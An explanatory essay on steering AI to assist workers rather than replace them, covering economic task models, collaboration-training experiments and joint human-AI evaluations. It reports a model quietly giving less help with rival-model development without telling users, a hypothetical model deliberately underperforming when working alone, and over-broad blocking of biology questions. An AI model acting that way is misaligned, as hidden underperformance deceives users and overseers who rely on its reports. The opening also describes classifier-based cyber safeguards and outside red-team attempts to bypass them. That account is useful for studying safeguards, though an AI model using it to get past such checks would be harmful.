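With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic left the hacking ability in the model and restricted who could use it. Anthropic explained when it released them in June that the two are configurations of a single model. Mythos 5 is for trusted partners, and Fable 5 is for everyone else, with extra safeguards for fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. If it flags something, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the request. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, although its underlying model is better at hacking than any other the company had tested up to then.

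Classifiers had a much larger effect than any change in training that Anthropic reported. Switching them on cut Opus 4.8's CyberGym score from 78.8% to 1.0% and its Firefox score to zero. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It hired outside firms to test the similar safeguards on Opus 5. One firm spent about 100 hours trying to get past them and completed a single task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Two other firms completed no tasks.

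Most customers seem to notice little of this. More than 95% of sessions stay on Fable 5 throughout, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal website and so a weak source. But some people with legitimate questions get the weaker model. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch.

The blocks also affected programmers who wanted to secure their own software. Anthropic loosened the rules for Opus 5, which is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that developers work with. It is still not allowed to look for them in programs whose source code is unavailable, since attackers do this more often than defenders do. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to trigger about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Security professionals can also apply to have some of the blocks lifted.

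Anthropic also restricted one ordinary business activity, developing rival frontier models. At first, Fable 5 gave less help with this work without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to jc-aiwiki. After an angry reaction, Anthropic backed down within 48 hours, and users now see when the system moves them to Opus 4.8, according to Mowshowitz's review. He thought the restriction itself was legitimate, even if the motive was partly competitive.

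Anthropic kept using classifiers as its models improved. In September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which were again two forms of one model. Opus 5.5 followed, and was the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. Anthropic had given Opus 5 looser safeguards partly because it was worse at exploiting flaws, but evidently decided that Opus 5.5 needed stricter ones.

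### What carries over to jobs

Hacking ability should be easier to hold back than skill at office work, because Anthropic wanted less of it in most of its models and could leave out training on hacking without disappointing many customers. Opus 5 still learned to find software flaws almost as well as the best model available, apparently because good programmers already have most of the skills needed. Bookkeeping also draws on skills that a general model needs anyway, so a developer that only stopped training its models on bookkeeping should expect them to keep improving at it.

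The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them looks more promising for steering. It suggests that a model without practice at a whole job might become good enough at parts of it to help a person before it could do the whole job alone. But the hacking results are only weak evidence for this, because the gap may have other causes and was closing within months. Companies also have an incentive to give models practice at whole jobs in office work. Anthropic advertised Opus 5 partly on its record at completing business tasks from start to finish.

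Classifiers separate uses more sharply, but they need some sign of what a request is for. In security there is often a sign, such as whether the customer has a program's source code. But a request to match invoices to a bank statement looks the same whether it comes from a bookkeeper or from a firm that has just dismissed its bookkeeper. To treat the two customers differently, the developer would need to know something about them, as it does when it vets security professionals.

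Anthropic's restriction on building rival models is the closest precedent for refusing a whole line of work. It shows that a developer can impose such a restriction on a model already on sale without retraining it. But Anthropic expected to affect only about one request in 3,000, and it was protecting its own business, whereas blocking bookkeeping would drive customers away.

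## What do economists mean by steering AI, and what do they assume about the technology?

Economists who want to steer AI ask how an innovation changes the demand for labor, and whether different incentives would have produced a different innovation. They seldom discuss which capabilities a model should have. They usually start from a theory of automation that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018 and extended in 2019.

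### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In this theory, making any product takes many tasks, and a job is a bundle of them. As *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) summarises it, a new technology changes the cost of having a machine or a person do some of these tasks, and firms then adjust their mix of machines and people.

Automation has two opposing effects on workers. The displacement effect lowers demand for labour, because machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises demand for labour, because cheaper production lets firms sell more, so they need more people for the remaining tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models the change in wages as the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. Workers also gain when innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*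 (2026), labour's share of income rises or falls depending on whether new tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones.

"So-so" automation displaces workers without raising productivity enough to make up for it. The usual example is the self-checkout till, where customers do the cashier's work and the shop saves too little to expand or to hire people for anything else. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank that opposes steering, also uses this example in its essay *AI*. Industrial robots also seem to have displaced more work than they created in the places that adopted them. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

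The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz use a version of the task model that is simple enough to calculate by hand. It appears in Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), a draft of their paper *Steering Technological Progress*. If *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and *A* the share of tasks that firms have automated, then

output = (*K*/*A*)ᴬ × (*L*/(1 − *A*))¹⁻ᴬ

Capital owners receive the share *A* of output as income, and workers receive the rest. With 40 units of capital and 60 of labour, the formula gives these results.

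| Share of tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 20% | 91 | 73 | 18 |
| 30% | 98 | 69 | 29 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Competing firms automate 40% of tasks because that produces the most output. The early steps raise workers' income, since output grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks. No firm makes a mistake here, but the last step, from 30% to 40%, is still so-so automation because it adds only 2 to output and lowers workers' income by more than 8.

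### Why firms might choose the wrong technology

Steering AI makes sense only if innovation could take more than one direction. Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Not All Is Well with AI*, a World Bank presentation, that the direction depends on policy and business models. Subsidies for capital encourage firms to automate, and technology companies that make their money selling software to large firms naturally sell tools for automating production. The argument also applies to how researchers measure progress. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes testing how well people and AI perform together, partly to change what developers have an incentive to build.

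Bargaining power can also distort the choice. In their draft, Korinek and Stiglitz consider a firm that can make its production more specialised. Specialisation raises output, but it also makes each worker harder to replace, so workers can bargain for higher wages. Suppose a firm produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. If it simplifies the jobs so that anyone can do them, output might fall to 98 and wages to 50. The firm's profit would then rise from 40 to 48, although the economy would produce less.

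There is some evidence that firms behave like this. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites research by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which firms aimed automation at tasks whose workers earned more than they could have elsewhere.

### Five kinds of technology

The same paper defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if it is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

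Acemoglu and his co-authors sort technologies into five kinds, mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain, because electricians get more done but the price of their work may fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason | Ambiguous |
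| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Falls, because the robot replaces the skill | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics and occupancy sensors | Rises, because buildings need people who understand these systems | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for the technician and may fall for those who did the test before | Ambiguous |

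Acemoglu and colleagues consider only technologies that create new tasks "unambiguously pro-worker". Better tools for existing tasks may or may not raise wages, and tools that spread expertise give some workers new competitors. New tasks need expertise that few people have yet, so workers who take them up undercut hardly anyone. Technologies that create new tasks also raise labour's share of income, because people do a larger share of the tasks. The effect can be large over time. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialities that didn't exist in 1940.

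"Unambiguously" is still a strong word, because new work doesn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. Also, not every new job is a new task in this sense. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were low-paid warehouse and delivery jobs requiring skills that were already common or easy to learn.

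This classification sets a higher standard than the usual contrast between augmentation and automation. A chatbot that helps a bookkeeper finish the same accounts in half the time augments her work, but by these definitions it may or may not benefit bookkeepers. An AI company could therefore shift its product towards augmentation without making it pro-worker.

### Twenty workers and a better tool

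Suppose a firm employs twenty people, and a new tool doubles what each of them can produce. Labour is the firm's only cost, and competition forces it to cut prices as its costs fall, so the price halves. What happens to the jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* stays constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2ᵉ. Each worker now produces twice as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of

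2ᵉ / 2 = 2ᵉ⁻¹

If *e* is 0.5, sales rise by 41% and the firm needs about 14 workers. If *e* is 1, sales double and all 20 keep their jobs. If *e* is 2, sales quadruple and the firm needs 40.

The same tool assists a person in all three cases. Its training doesn't determine *e*, which depends on how much more of the product customers want when it gets cheaper. A company that must file one set of accounts a year won't file two because the price has halved, but it might start asking for monthly forecasts that it couldn't afford before.

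The calculation covers only one line of work. When *e* is 0.5, customers spend 29% less on the product and can spend the difference on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that prices fall. If the firm faced no competition and kept its old price, its sales wouldn't change and it would need only ten workers.

Taxi driving shows how hard it can be to call the result good or bad, because new technology helped people who wanted to become drivers but hurt many who already were. Korinek and Stiglitz use navigation systems as an example of AI that augments workers, because these let people who don't know a city drive for a living. In slides from 2022, they contrast Google Maps, which has enabled millions to earn money as drivers, with Google's self-driving cars, which threaten to put millions out of work. Yet in their 2021 draft they say that ride-sharing platforms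 seem to have lowered drivers' returns, as one would expect if demand were inelastic. Acemoglu and colleagues don't count ride-hailing as pro-worker. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew rapidly between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average.

### The planner's problem

Korinek and Stiglitz ask which technology a government should want if it cares about who receives the income. Their answer depends on whether the innovation complements labour, how much of the product's value goes to labour, and how well off the affected workers are. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's plain-language account from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, adds two more factors, the size of the market and the elasticity of demand.

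In the 2021 draft, *A* stands for any feature of technology that firms can choose, including the share of tasks they automate. People earn what their labour or capital adds to output. Firms choose the *A* that makes output as large as possible. An imaginary planner chooses *A* to maximise people's well-being instead, and can't tax one person to pay another. The planner keeps changing the technology until

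sum over all people of (weight × value of an extra dollar × change in earnings) = 0

where the weight is how much the planner cares about each person, and the value of an extra dollar is higher for poorer people. All output goes to somebody as earnings, so firms effectively stop where the plain sum of the changes in earnings is zero. The two rules differ only in the weighting. The planner will give up some output if this moves enough income to people who need it more, and can get firms to do the same by taxing or subsidising their choice of technology.

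In the table of automated tasks, workers' income peaks when about 17% of tasks are automated. A planner who cared only about workers would stop there, while one who also cared about capital owners would automate more.

Steering is a second-best policy in this model. If a government could redistribute income without loss, it would let firms automate 40% of tasks and produce 100. It could then give workers 73 and leave capital owners 27. Holding automation at 20% also gives workers 73, but leaves capital owners only 18.

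Real tax systems lose some of the money they redistribute, through administration and because people work or invest less. Reducing automation from 40% to 30% costs capital owners 10.6 and gives workers 8.5, so it is better than taxes and benefits only if taxes and benefits lose more than about a fifth of the money. This fits a general result in Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), the latest version of *Steering Technological Progress*, that steering is worth more when social safety nets are less efficient. At the other extreme, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes an economy where taxes on wages do no damage because people work the same amount whatever they earn. In that economy, redistribution alone can leave every group of workers better off from AI.

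### When redistribution takes over

In the 2026 version, the benefits of steering grow at first as technology makes labour less valuable. Past a critical threshold, they shrink, and the best policy shifts towards more redistribution.

A simple calculation, separate from their model, gives one reason why such a threshold can exist. It assumes two equally large groups, workers and capital owners, who together earn 100. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Steering can raise wages by 10% at the expense of capital owners, without reducing output. The government can also tax capital owners, but half the money is lost before it reaches workers, so it taxes them only when a dollar is worth more than twice as much to a worker as to a capital owner. The benefit of steering is the amount of money it moves to workers, multiplied by how much more each dollar is worth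 to them than to capital owners.

| Workers' earnings before any policy | Value of a dollar to a worker, compared with a capital owner | Amount steering moves | Benefit of steering | Tax on capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 33 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 35 |

As workers' earnings fall from 50 to 33, each dollar that steering moves does more good. Below 33, the government starts redistributing, which stops the value of a dollar to workers from rising further. As wages keep falling, a 10% raise also amounts to less money, so steering achieves less and less. The threshold depends on the assumptions, especially how much money the tax system loses.

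Korinek concludes that governments should steer AI now and also build the institutions that people would need if machines could eventually do almost all work more cheaply. In his account for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, steering gives governments time to build those institutions. Korinek and Stiglitz find that as labour loses value, steering should aim less at making workers productive and more at human well-being.

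Acemoglu and colleagues are more hopeful about labour. They think AI that can outperform people at most work is a long way off, and that AI will usually be better at collaborating with experts than at replacing them. Their main reason is that a tool that works alone has to be nearly flawless, while a doctor can benefit from a stethoscope that doesn't catch everything. This is a good argument at any given moment, but it weakens as models learn to finish longer tasks unaided. If they keep improving, more occupations will reach the point where Korinek and Stiglitz would rely on redistribution.

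### Products have labour effects, but does a model?

Both groups of economists assume that someone can know and choose an innovation's effect on labour in advance. In the Korinek–Stiglitz model, the planner knows how every possible *A* would change everyone's earnings. To use the five categories, someone must likewise predict what a technology will do before deciding whether to encourage it.

The assumption is reasonable for many products. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides untrained people through the work step by step, so an airline no longer needs certified technicians. Another suggests tests and repairs to a trained technician, who still has to judge them. The third teaches aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft, a field with few experts so far. The maker of each tool decides who it is for and how much the user has to know, and can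 make a decent guess at how it will affect technicians' pay.

But all three tools could run on the same AI model. It would need knowledge of aircraft and the ability to interpret photographs and explain a procedure, whether the user was an expert or a beginner. People would also use the model in accountancy, publishing and thousands of other trades, each with its own elasticity of demand. Its effect on labour is the sum of what all its users do with it, so choosing a model isn't the same as choosing a single *A*, in Korinek and Stiglitz's terms. The developer can't know most of those uses when training begins.

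Acemoglu and colleagues largely accept this. They describe pro-worker AI as a different vision of how to use existing and emerging technologies, "not a fundamentally distinct technology". They also accept that AI acquires abilities nobody engineered into it, but they see this as a reason for optimism, because an AI that isn't bound by fixed rules can help people with work that takes judgement.

Even a product's effect may not be settled when it goes on sale. One of their examples, Empowerment Companion, is an assistant that guides cleaners through their work orders and checks the results by camera. They compare it with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little, but the assistant is meant to support workers' autonomy, while the app is apparently meant to control them. They admit they can't predict whether employers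 will find it more profitable to use the assistant for surveillance.

A general model may still tend to shift work towards people or towards machines overall. In an endnote, Acemoglu and colleagues say that improving machines at one existing task barely changes the division of labour, but that making them more productive at all tasks would shift work towards them, somewhat as automation does. They don't apply this to AI models, but it seems to fit Clark's rising tide and suggests that a developer who simply makes a model better at everything is not neutral between people and machines.

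### Can anyone know in advance?

The Economic Innovation Group objects that policymakers can't know enough to steer AI. Even inventors often can't predict how people will use their inventions. Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964, years before people used lasers to read barcodes or carry telephone calls.

The essay argues that to identify a so-so technology, officials would have to predict whether it will complement workers or replace them, and how this will change the tasks people do. They would also have to predict how much it will raise productivity and whether that will create jobs, perhaps at the firm's suppliers or customers. And they would have to know which later inventions might never appear if they discouraged this one. The essay adds that large AI companies understand the technology better than regulators do, and could get rules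 written in their favour.

The essay's main historical example is the automatic telephone exchange. Switchboard operator was among the most common jobs for American women when AT&T introduced mechanical switching. Many operators lost their jobs, and those who found new ones often earned less. But younger women found other work without a large fall in wages, and the exchanges led to the digital switches behind modern telecommunications. The essay concludes that governments should help displaced workers instead of trying to choose among technologies.

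Korinek and Stiglitz had already conceded part of this in 2021, when they wrote that the more fundamental an innovation is, the more unknowns there are and the harder it is to apply their policies. A general AI model is about as fundamental as an innovation can be. But they also argued that people have some idea who will gain or lose from a great deal of innovation, and that innovators may know when policymakers don't. A government could also commit to act once the effects become clear.

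Such a commitment would answer much of the objection. Officials wouldn't have to forecast anything, and a company that expected to be taxed if its products displaced workers would have a reason to forecast the effects itself. Officials would still have to measure those effects, which the Economic Innovation Group considers difficult in itself. Their response might also come too late for the people affected, as it would have for the switchboard operators.

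Economists can also estimate some of what they need beforehand. For example, they can roughly estimate *e* from how much more bookkeeping firms bought when its price fell in the past, although *e* may change once the price falls further than it ever has. Such estimates help with a bookkeeping product, but much less with a general model whose uses nobody has listed.

The reply is weakest on inventions that steering might prevent. The prospect of a later tax can discourage a company from building something, and nobody can measure the effects of a technology that doesn't exist. But leaving AI alone wouldn't avoid this problem. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the American tax code already burdens firms that hire people much more than firms that invest in algorithms to automate the work. If so, governments already influence which inventions appear, without knowing which ones they are preventing.

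## Can a model be trained to assist workers but not replace them?

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three aircraft-maintenance tools that would affect technicians differently, yet all three could run on the same model. A developer might want to train a model that is itself limited to assisting, so that it helps a person do a task but is no use to a firm that wants the task done without a person. Nobody seems to have done this, but researchers have trained models to collaborate better, and their experiments give some idea of what this kind of training can change.

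### One draft, two uses

Suppose a model drafts replies to customers who want refunds, and a clerk reads each draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it. The firm could replace the clerk with a little software that sends the drafts directly. The model would receive the same requests either way, so it could not follow a rule to assist the clerk but not replace them.

If the clerk catches every mistake, the firm saves money by dropping the check when

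share of drafts that are wrong × cost of a mistake < cost of checking a draft

If checking a draft costs $1 and each mistake costs $20, the clerk is worth paying for as long as more than 5% of drafts are wrong. A developer that cuts the error rate from 10% to 2% makes the clerk's work easier but also removes the firm's reason for employing her.

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) expects firms to act on this sort of calculation. He writes that when machines replicate human abilities, managers "can and often will replace humans in those tasks". When machines instead complement people, those people remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power.

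The argument is weaker when the worker contributes something the model doesn't have. If the clerk knows that a warehouse flooded last week, or phones customers whose letters make no sense, sending the drafts directly loses that contribution. The firm would first have to connect the model to the warehouse's records and a telephone line, which takes time and money but doesn't require a different model.

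### How assistance can train the replacement

An assistant may also produce the data that a later model needs to work alone. Each time the clerk corrects a draft, the software can record the letter, the model's attempt and her improved version. If 200 clerks each correct 25 drafts a day for 220 days, the firm has 1.1 million examples in a year. These are unusually valuable because they show an expert's judgement in cases where the model failed. Amodei describes companies improving their models by collecting tasks that show their weaknesses, and these clerks would collect such tasks as part of their normal work.

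If the firm or its AI supplier trains the next model on these records, that model will need fewer corrections, and the clerks will have less leverage to ask for a raise. The first model did assist the clerks, but it also gave their employer a way to capture skills that nobody had written down. This matters most in fields where a shortage of data had been protecting people's jobs.

How far this goes depends on factors outside the model, including what gets recorded and who may use it. A corrected draft shows what the clerk changed but often not why, and conversations in the corridor aren't recorded. A contract could forbid the supplier to train on the records, or the clerks could have rights over them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider intellectual property protection for workers' expertise, among other policies. Customers may also want a person to be accountable for some decisions, even if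 a model could make them well.

### Assisting whom?

A developer that wanted to assist workers would also have to decide which workers to assist. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that automating one person's task can augment another person. Navigation software, for example, helped new taxi drivers by replacing street knowledge that most London drivers had spent three or four years acquiring.

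In their model, a job has two halves, and the firm's output equals the smaller of the amounts done in each half. Only skilled workers can do the first half well. Suppose a skilled worker who splits her day between the two halves produces 100 and is scarce enough to earn nearly all of it, while other people earn 60 elsewhere. If AI takes over the skilled half, anyone can spend the whole day on the other half. That would double output to 200, but dividing the job between a person and a machine loses 30% of that, leaving 140. If the AI costs 56, the firm has 84 left to pay the worker.

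When firms compete for workers, everyone in this example earns 84, which is 16 less than before for the skilled worker and 24 more for each unskilled worker. With two unskilled workers for every skilled one, the three together earn 252, up from 220. If everybody already had the skill, as Acemoglu assumed in the version that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb adapted, nobody would gain. Skilled workers could lose pay even if their employer didn't adopt AI, because the employer could threaten to adopt it.

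Gans applied this to teaching in a 2026 reply to Acemoglu and colleagues, who had praised an AI tool that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil. He wrote that the tool might give teachers new and more sophisticated work, but might also make their expertise less scarce by letting more people teach well. He pointed out that schools also make literacy less scarce, and he couldn't recall anyone objecting to universal education for that reason. A model asked to help plan a lesson has no way to determine which of these effects its answer will contribute to.

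### The case for designing collaborators

*A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) argues that design matters more than this suggests. Autor is an economist who also worked on the pro-worker paper with Acemoglu, and Manyika is a senior executive at Google. They accept that AI both automates and collaborates, often within one product, but in any single task it does one or the other, depending on how developers design it and how people choose to use it.

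Two devices in an airliner's cockpit illustrate the difference between replacing workers and assisting them. An autopilot flies the plane until it can't, then hands control to pilots who may be out of practice. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro, the autopilot disengaged, and the startled crew lost control of a plane that could still fly. A head-up display projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. Airlines have found fewer damaged tails and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when automatic systems land the plane.

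Autor and Manyika conclude that an automation tool that falls short also makes a bad collaborator, because it interferes with the expertise it was supposed to replace. Capability alone doesn't necessarily make a system a good assistant, so developers have to design for collaboration, for example by making the system show its reasoning and its uncertainty.

A good assistant can become a substitute for the worker it helps. A head-up display can't land a plane because nobody has connected it to the controls, but a firm can easily connect a language model to the systems a task requires. Autor and Manyika themselves expect that the medical systems that now advise doctors will take on some diagnostic tasks alone.

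Acemoglu told a panel that pro-worker tools need data from particular trades, high reliability and different architectures from those of general models, according to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*. An electrician's assistant, for instance, would draw on thousands of past jobs to help diagnose unusual faults. Acemoglu called the ambition to build artificial general intelligence "the enemy of pro-worker AI" because it favours systems that do more by themselves.

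This is hard to reconcile with the paper he wrote with Autor and Johnson, which says that pro-worker AI is not a fundamentally distinct technology. He may have been thinking of whole products, including the software around the model. The two kinds of AI can also be trained on the same data. Records of thousands of electrical faults and how experts fixed them could be used to train an excellent assistant, but a company that wanted to need fewer experts would collect the same records.

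Zana Buçinca, a researcher on the same panel, recommended designing systems that ask users for their own hypothesis before showing a recommendation, or that adjust their help to suit the user's skill and the task's difficulty. These techniques may help people maintain their skills. But a system that withholds its recommendation must already have one, so another product could show that recommendation immediately or act on it.

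### Rewarding the whole conversation

Acemoglu has also said that AI agents should be "optimized so that they can improve human capabilities", according to the MIT Stone Center. To train a model for this, a developer needs a way to score how much the model helps, and researchers have found at least two.

Post-training often rewards a model for one reply at a time, which favours an immediate answer over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded each reply for how the conversation went afterwards. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, play a user who had a goal in mind but described it vaguely at first. For each reply they wanted to score, they simulated the next two turns three times and averaged

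reward = task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

A third model rated interactivity from 0 to 1. The last term penalises conversations in which the user has to read and write a lot, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

In one example, the user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The original model also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't wanted. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences. Asking a question gets no credit for task success by itself, but after the simulated user answered, the model wrote a program that passed every test.

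The researchers compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The trained version in this table is the one with the highest interactivity scores.

| Measure | Original model | Original model, told to ask questions | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the user's goal (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
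| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing documents, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The researchers also asked 201 people to write something with help from one of the models. Those who had the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. So developers can grade a model on how well it helps a person, and even a crude simulated user gives a usable signal. Standing instructions alone achieved part of the improvement, but the model given those instructions asked redundant questions.

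### Teaching a model where to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that programming assistants often start well but keep going past a point where the programmer had something else in mind. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and stop when there was a decision to make.

The researchers used a mathematical quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's next action influences what happens later. Empowerment is hard to calculate, but it can't be larger than the uncertainty about that action. If the next word of a program is easy to guess, writing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the result, so an assistant might as well write it. But a word that is hard to guess may still be unimportant. A variable's name, for example, is often hard to guess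 but makes no difference to what the program does.

To make training examples, the researchers cut each program off at a random point and had a model estimate the probability of what came next. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability was above

2^(−η)

where η is a number they chose. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.40. Multiplying them in turn gives 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.34. With η at 0.32 the cutoff is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and stop. With η at 4 the cutoff is about 0.06, and it learns to write all five and probably more.

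A developer can therefore set how much the assistant does before handing back control, and a high enough η would make it finish the program. This is a small version of the "tilt" between augmentation and automation that Clark doubted companies could maintain.

The researchers tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, with another model, Gemma-3-27B, simulating the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with the new assistant than with one trained on ordinary continuations.

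They then ran a study with 18 people. They set η to 4 because participants in a pilot had liked that setting. Real programmers apparently wanted the assistant to do more than the simulated programmer did. For comparison, each person also used the original model with its suggestions cut off at 20 tokens. Fourteen said they preferred the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the original model, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the original model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study was too small to show much about whether the trained assistant made them better programmers.

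### Habit or lost ability?

Neither group tried to make its model worse at working alone. Their main results come from sessions with a real or simulated person, so they don't show whether the models got better or worse at solving the same problems unaided.

Another test by Wu and colleagues suggests that the training mainly gave the model a habit of asking questions. They gave it questions about a passage, some of them ambiguous, and recorded whether it answered or asked for clarification. The share of ambiguous questions that prompted it to ask rose from 16% to 53%, while the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. The model had become more inclined to ask even when it didn't need to, but that doesn't mean it had lost the ability to answer.

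The training method also left the model's original abilities intact. Wu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a typical size in this model, the addition at their settings has about 262,000 parameters, or 1.6% as many as the block. Anyone who has the files can leave out the addition and get the original model back. Jain and colleagues found that later training usually puts a thin wrapper over a model's abilities without removing them, even when it alters the original parameters.

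A customer may not need the files to make the trained model less interactive. Instructions alone raised the original model's interactivity from 46 to 62, so telling the trained model to answer at once and never ask questions would probably lower its score somewhat.

The experiments also show that a collaborative model may need little human involvement. In both, researchers used another model as the user. Ellis and colleagues' assistant stopped when a decision was needed, Gemma made the decision, and the two models wrote working programs without a person. These were only test arrangements, and the pairing worked because Gemma could already program. Wu and colleagues' simulated user also knew the goal in advance, which a replacement for a real customer would not. Still, a firm that found its assistant too deferential could have a second model answer the assistant's questions.

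Both groups also rewarded or valued saving the user's effort. Ellis and colleagues scored each correct program by

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

where the person does the reading and writing. Someone who writes a 300-token program without help gets 0.86. Someone who only reads and accepts a correct program of the same length gets 0.97. That is a sensible way to judge a tool, since people want help that saves them time. By the same measure, though, the best assistant leaves the person almost nothing to do. Whether the time saved costs anyone a job then depends on demand for the product, as in the example of the twenty workers.

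### Scoring a person and a model together

Most tests of AI measure what a model can do alone, so developers who compete on them make models better at working alone. *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and a model solve a task together.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, describes how to score them. The organisers fix who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to measure the result. Performance is then

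*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is the amount of computing the model may use and *L* is the number of minutes the person spends. Setting *L* to zero gives the model's score alone, and setting *K* to zero gives the person's. The researchers can also calculate how much an extra minute of the person's time adds.

It matters a great deal which of these numbers developers compete on. Here are invented scores for two models.

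| | Person alone | Model alone | Together | What the person adds to the model | What the model adds to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 75 | 35 | 25 |
| Model B | 50 | 78 | 80 | 2 | 30 |

Model B has the higher joint score and also improves the person's work more. But an employer that uses it gains just 2 points by keeping the person, which only the fifth column shows. A contest that ranked models by joint score could therefore reward the one that makes people least necessary.

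A developer could train a model to make that number as large as possible, but Model B could raise it from 2 to 60 just by deliberately scoring only 20 when it works alone. It would then be a true augment-only model, though an odd product, because it would be withholding an ability it still had. It would also have to recognise whether a person was taking part, and an employer could use another model to imitate one.

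Other researchers have started to build joint tests. *CentaurEval* (2025) describes programming tasks designed to be too hard for current models alone and slow and tedious for people alone, but solvable by the two together. The difficulty for models comes from requirements that are deliberately hard to infer. This is a demanding test of teamwork, but the person is needed only until a model can infer the requirements, so the tasks will have to change as models improve. *CentaurBench* (2026) sets out to compare how well models augment and automate real work tasks.

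*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, by Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, suggests giving software developers real problems from open-source projects. Some would work alone and others with AI, and the AI would also try the problems by itself. The developers would also try problems without AI before and after, to see whether the help had improved their own skills. A model that teaches its users could raise the value of their time, which a score for the human and AI together doesn't capture.

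Joint tests cost much more than ordinary ones because people are slow, expensive and different from one another. Simulated users are cheaper, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that none is yet widely trusted and that results from them may not apply to real people. *UpBench* (2025), a test built around freelance-style work, cites research showing that letting people correct a system could lower their trust in it even as it became more accurate. A simulated user would have to reproduce reactions like that. The Stanford project was still preparing its own evaluations when it published the page, so there is little evidence on whether joint tests change what companies build.

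### What a default is worth

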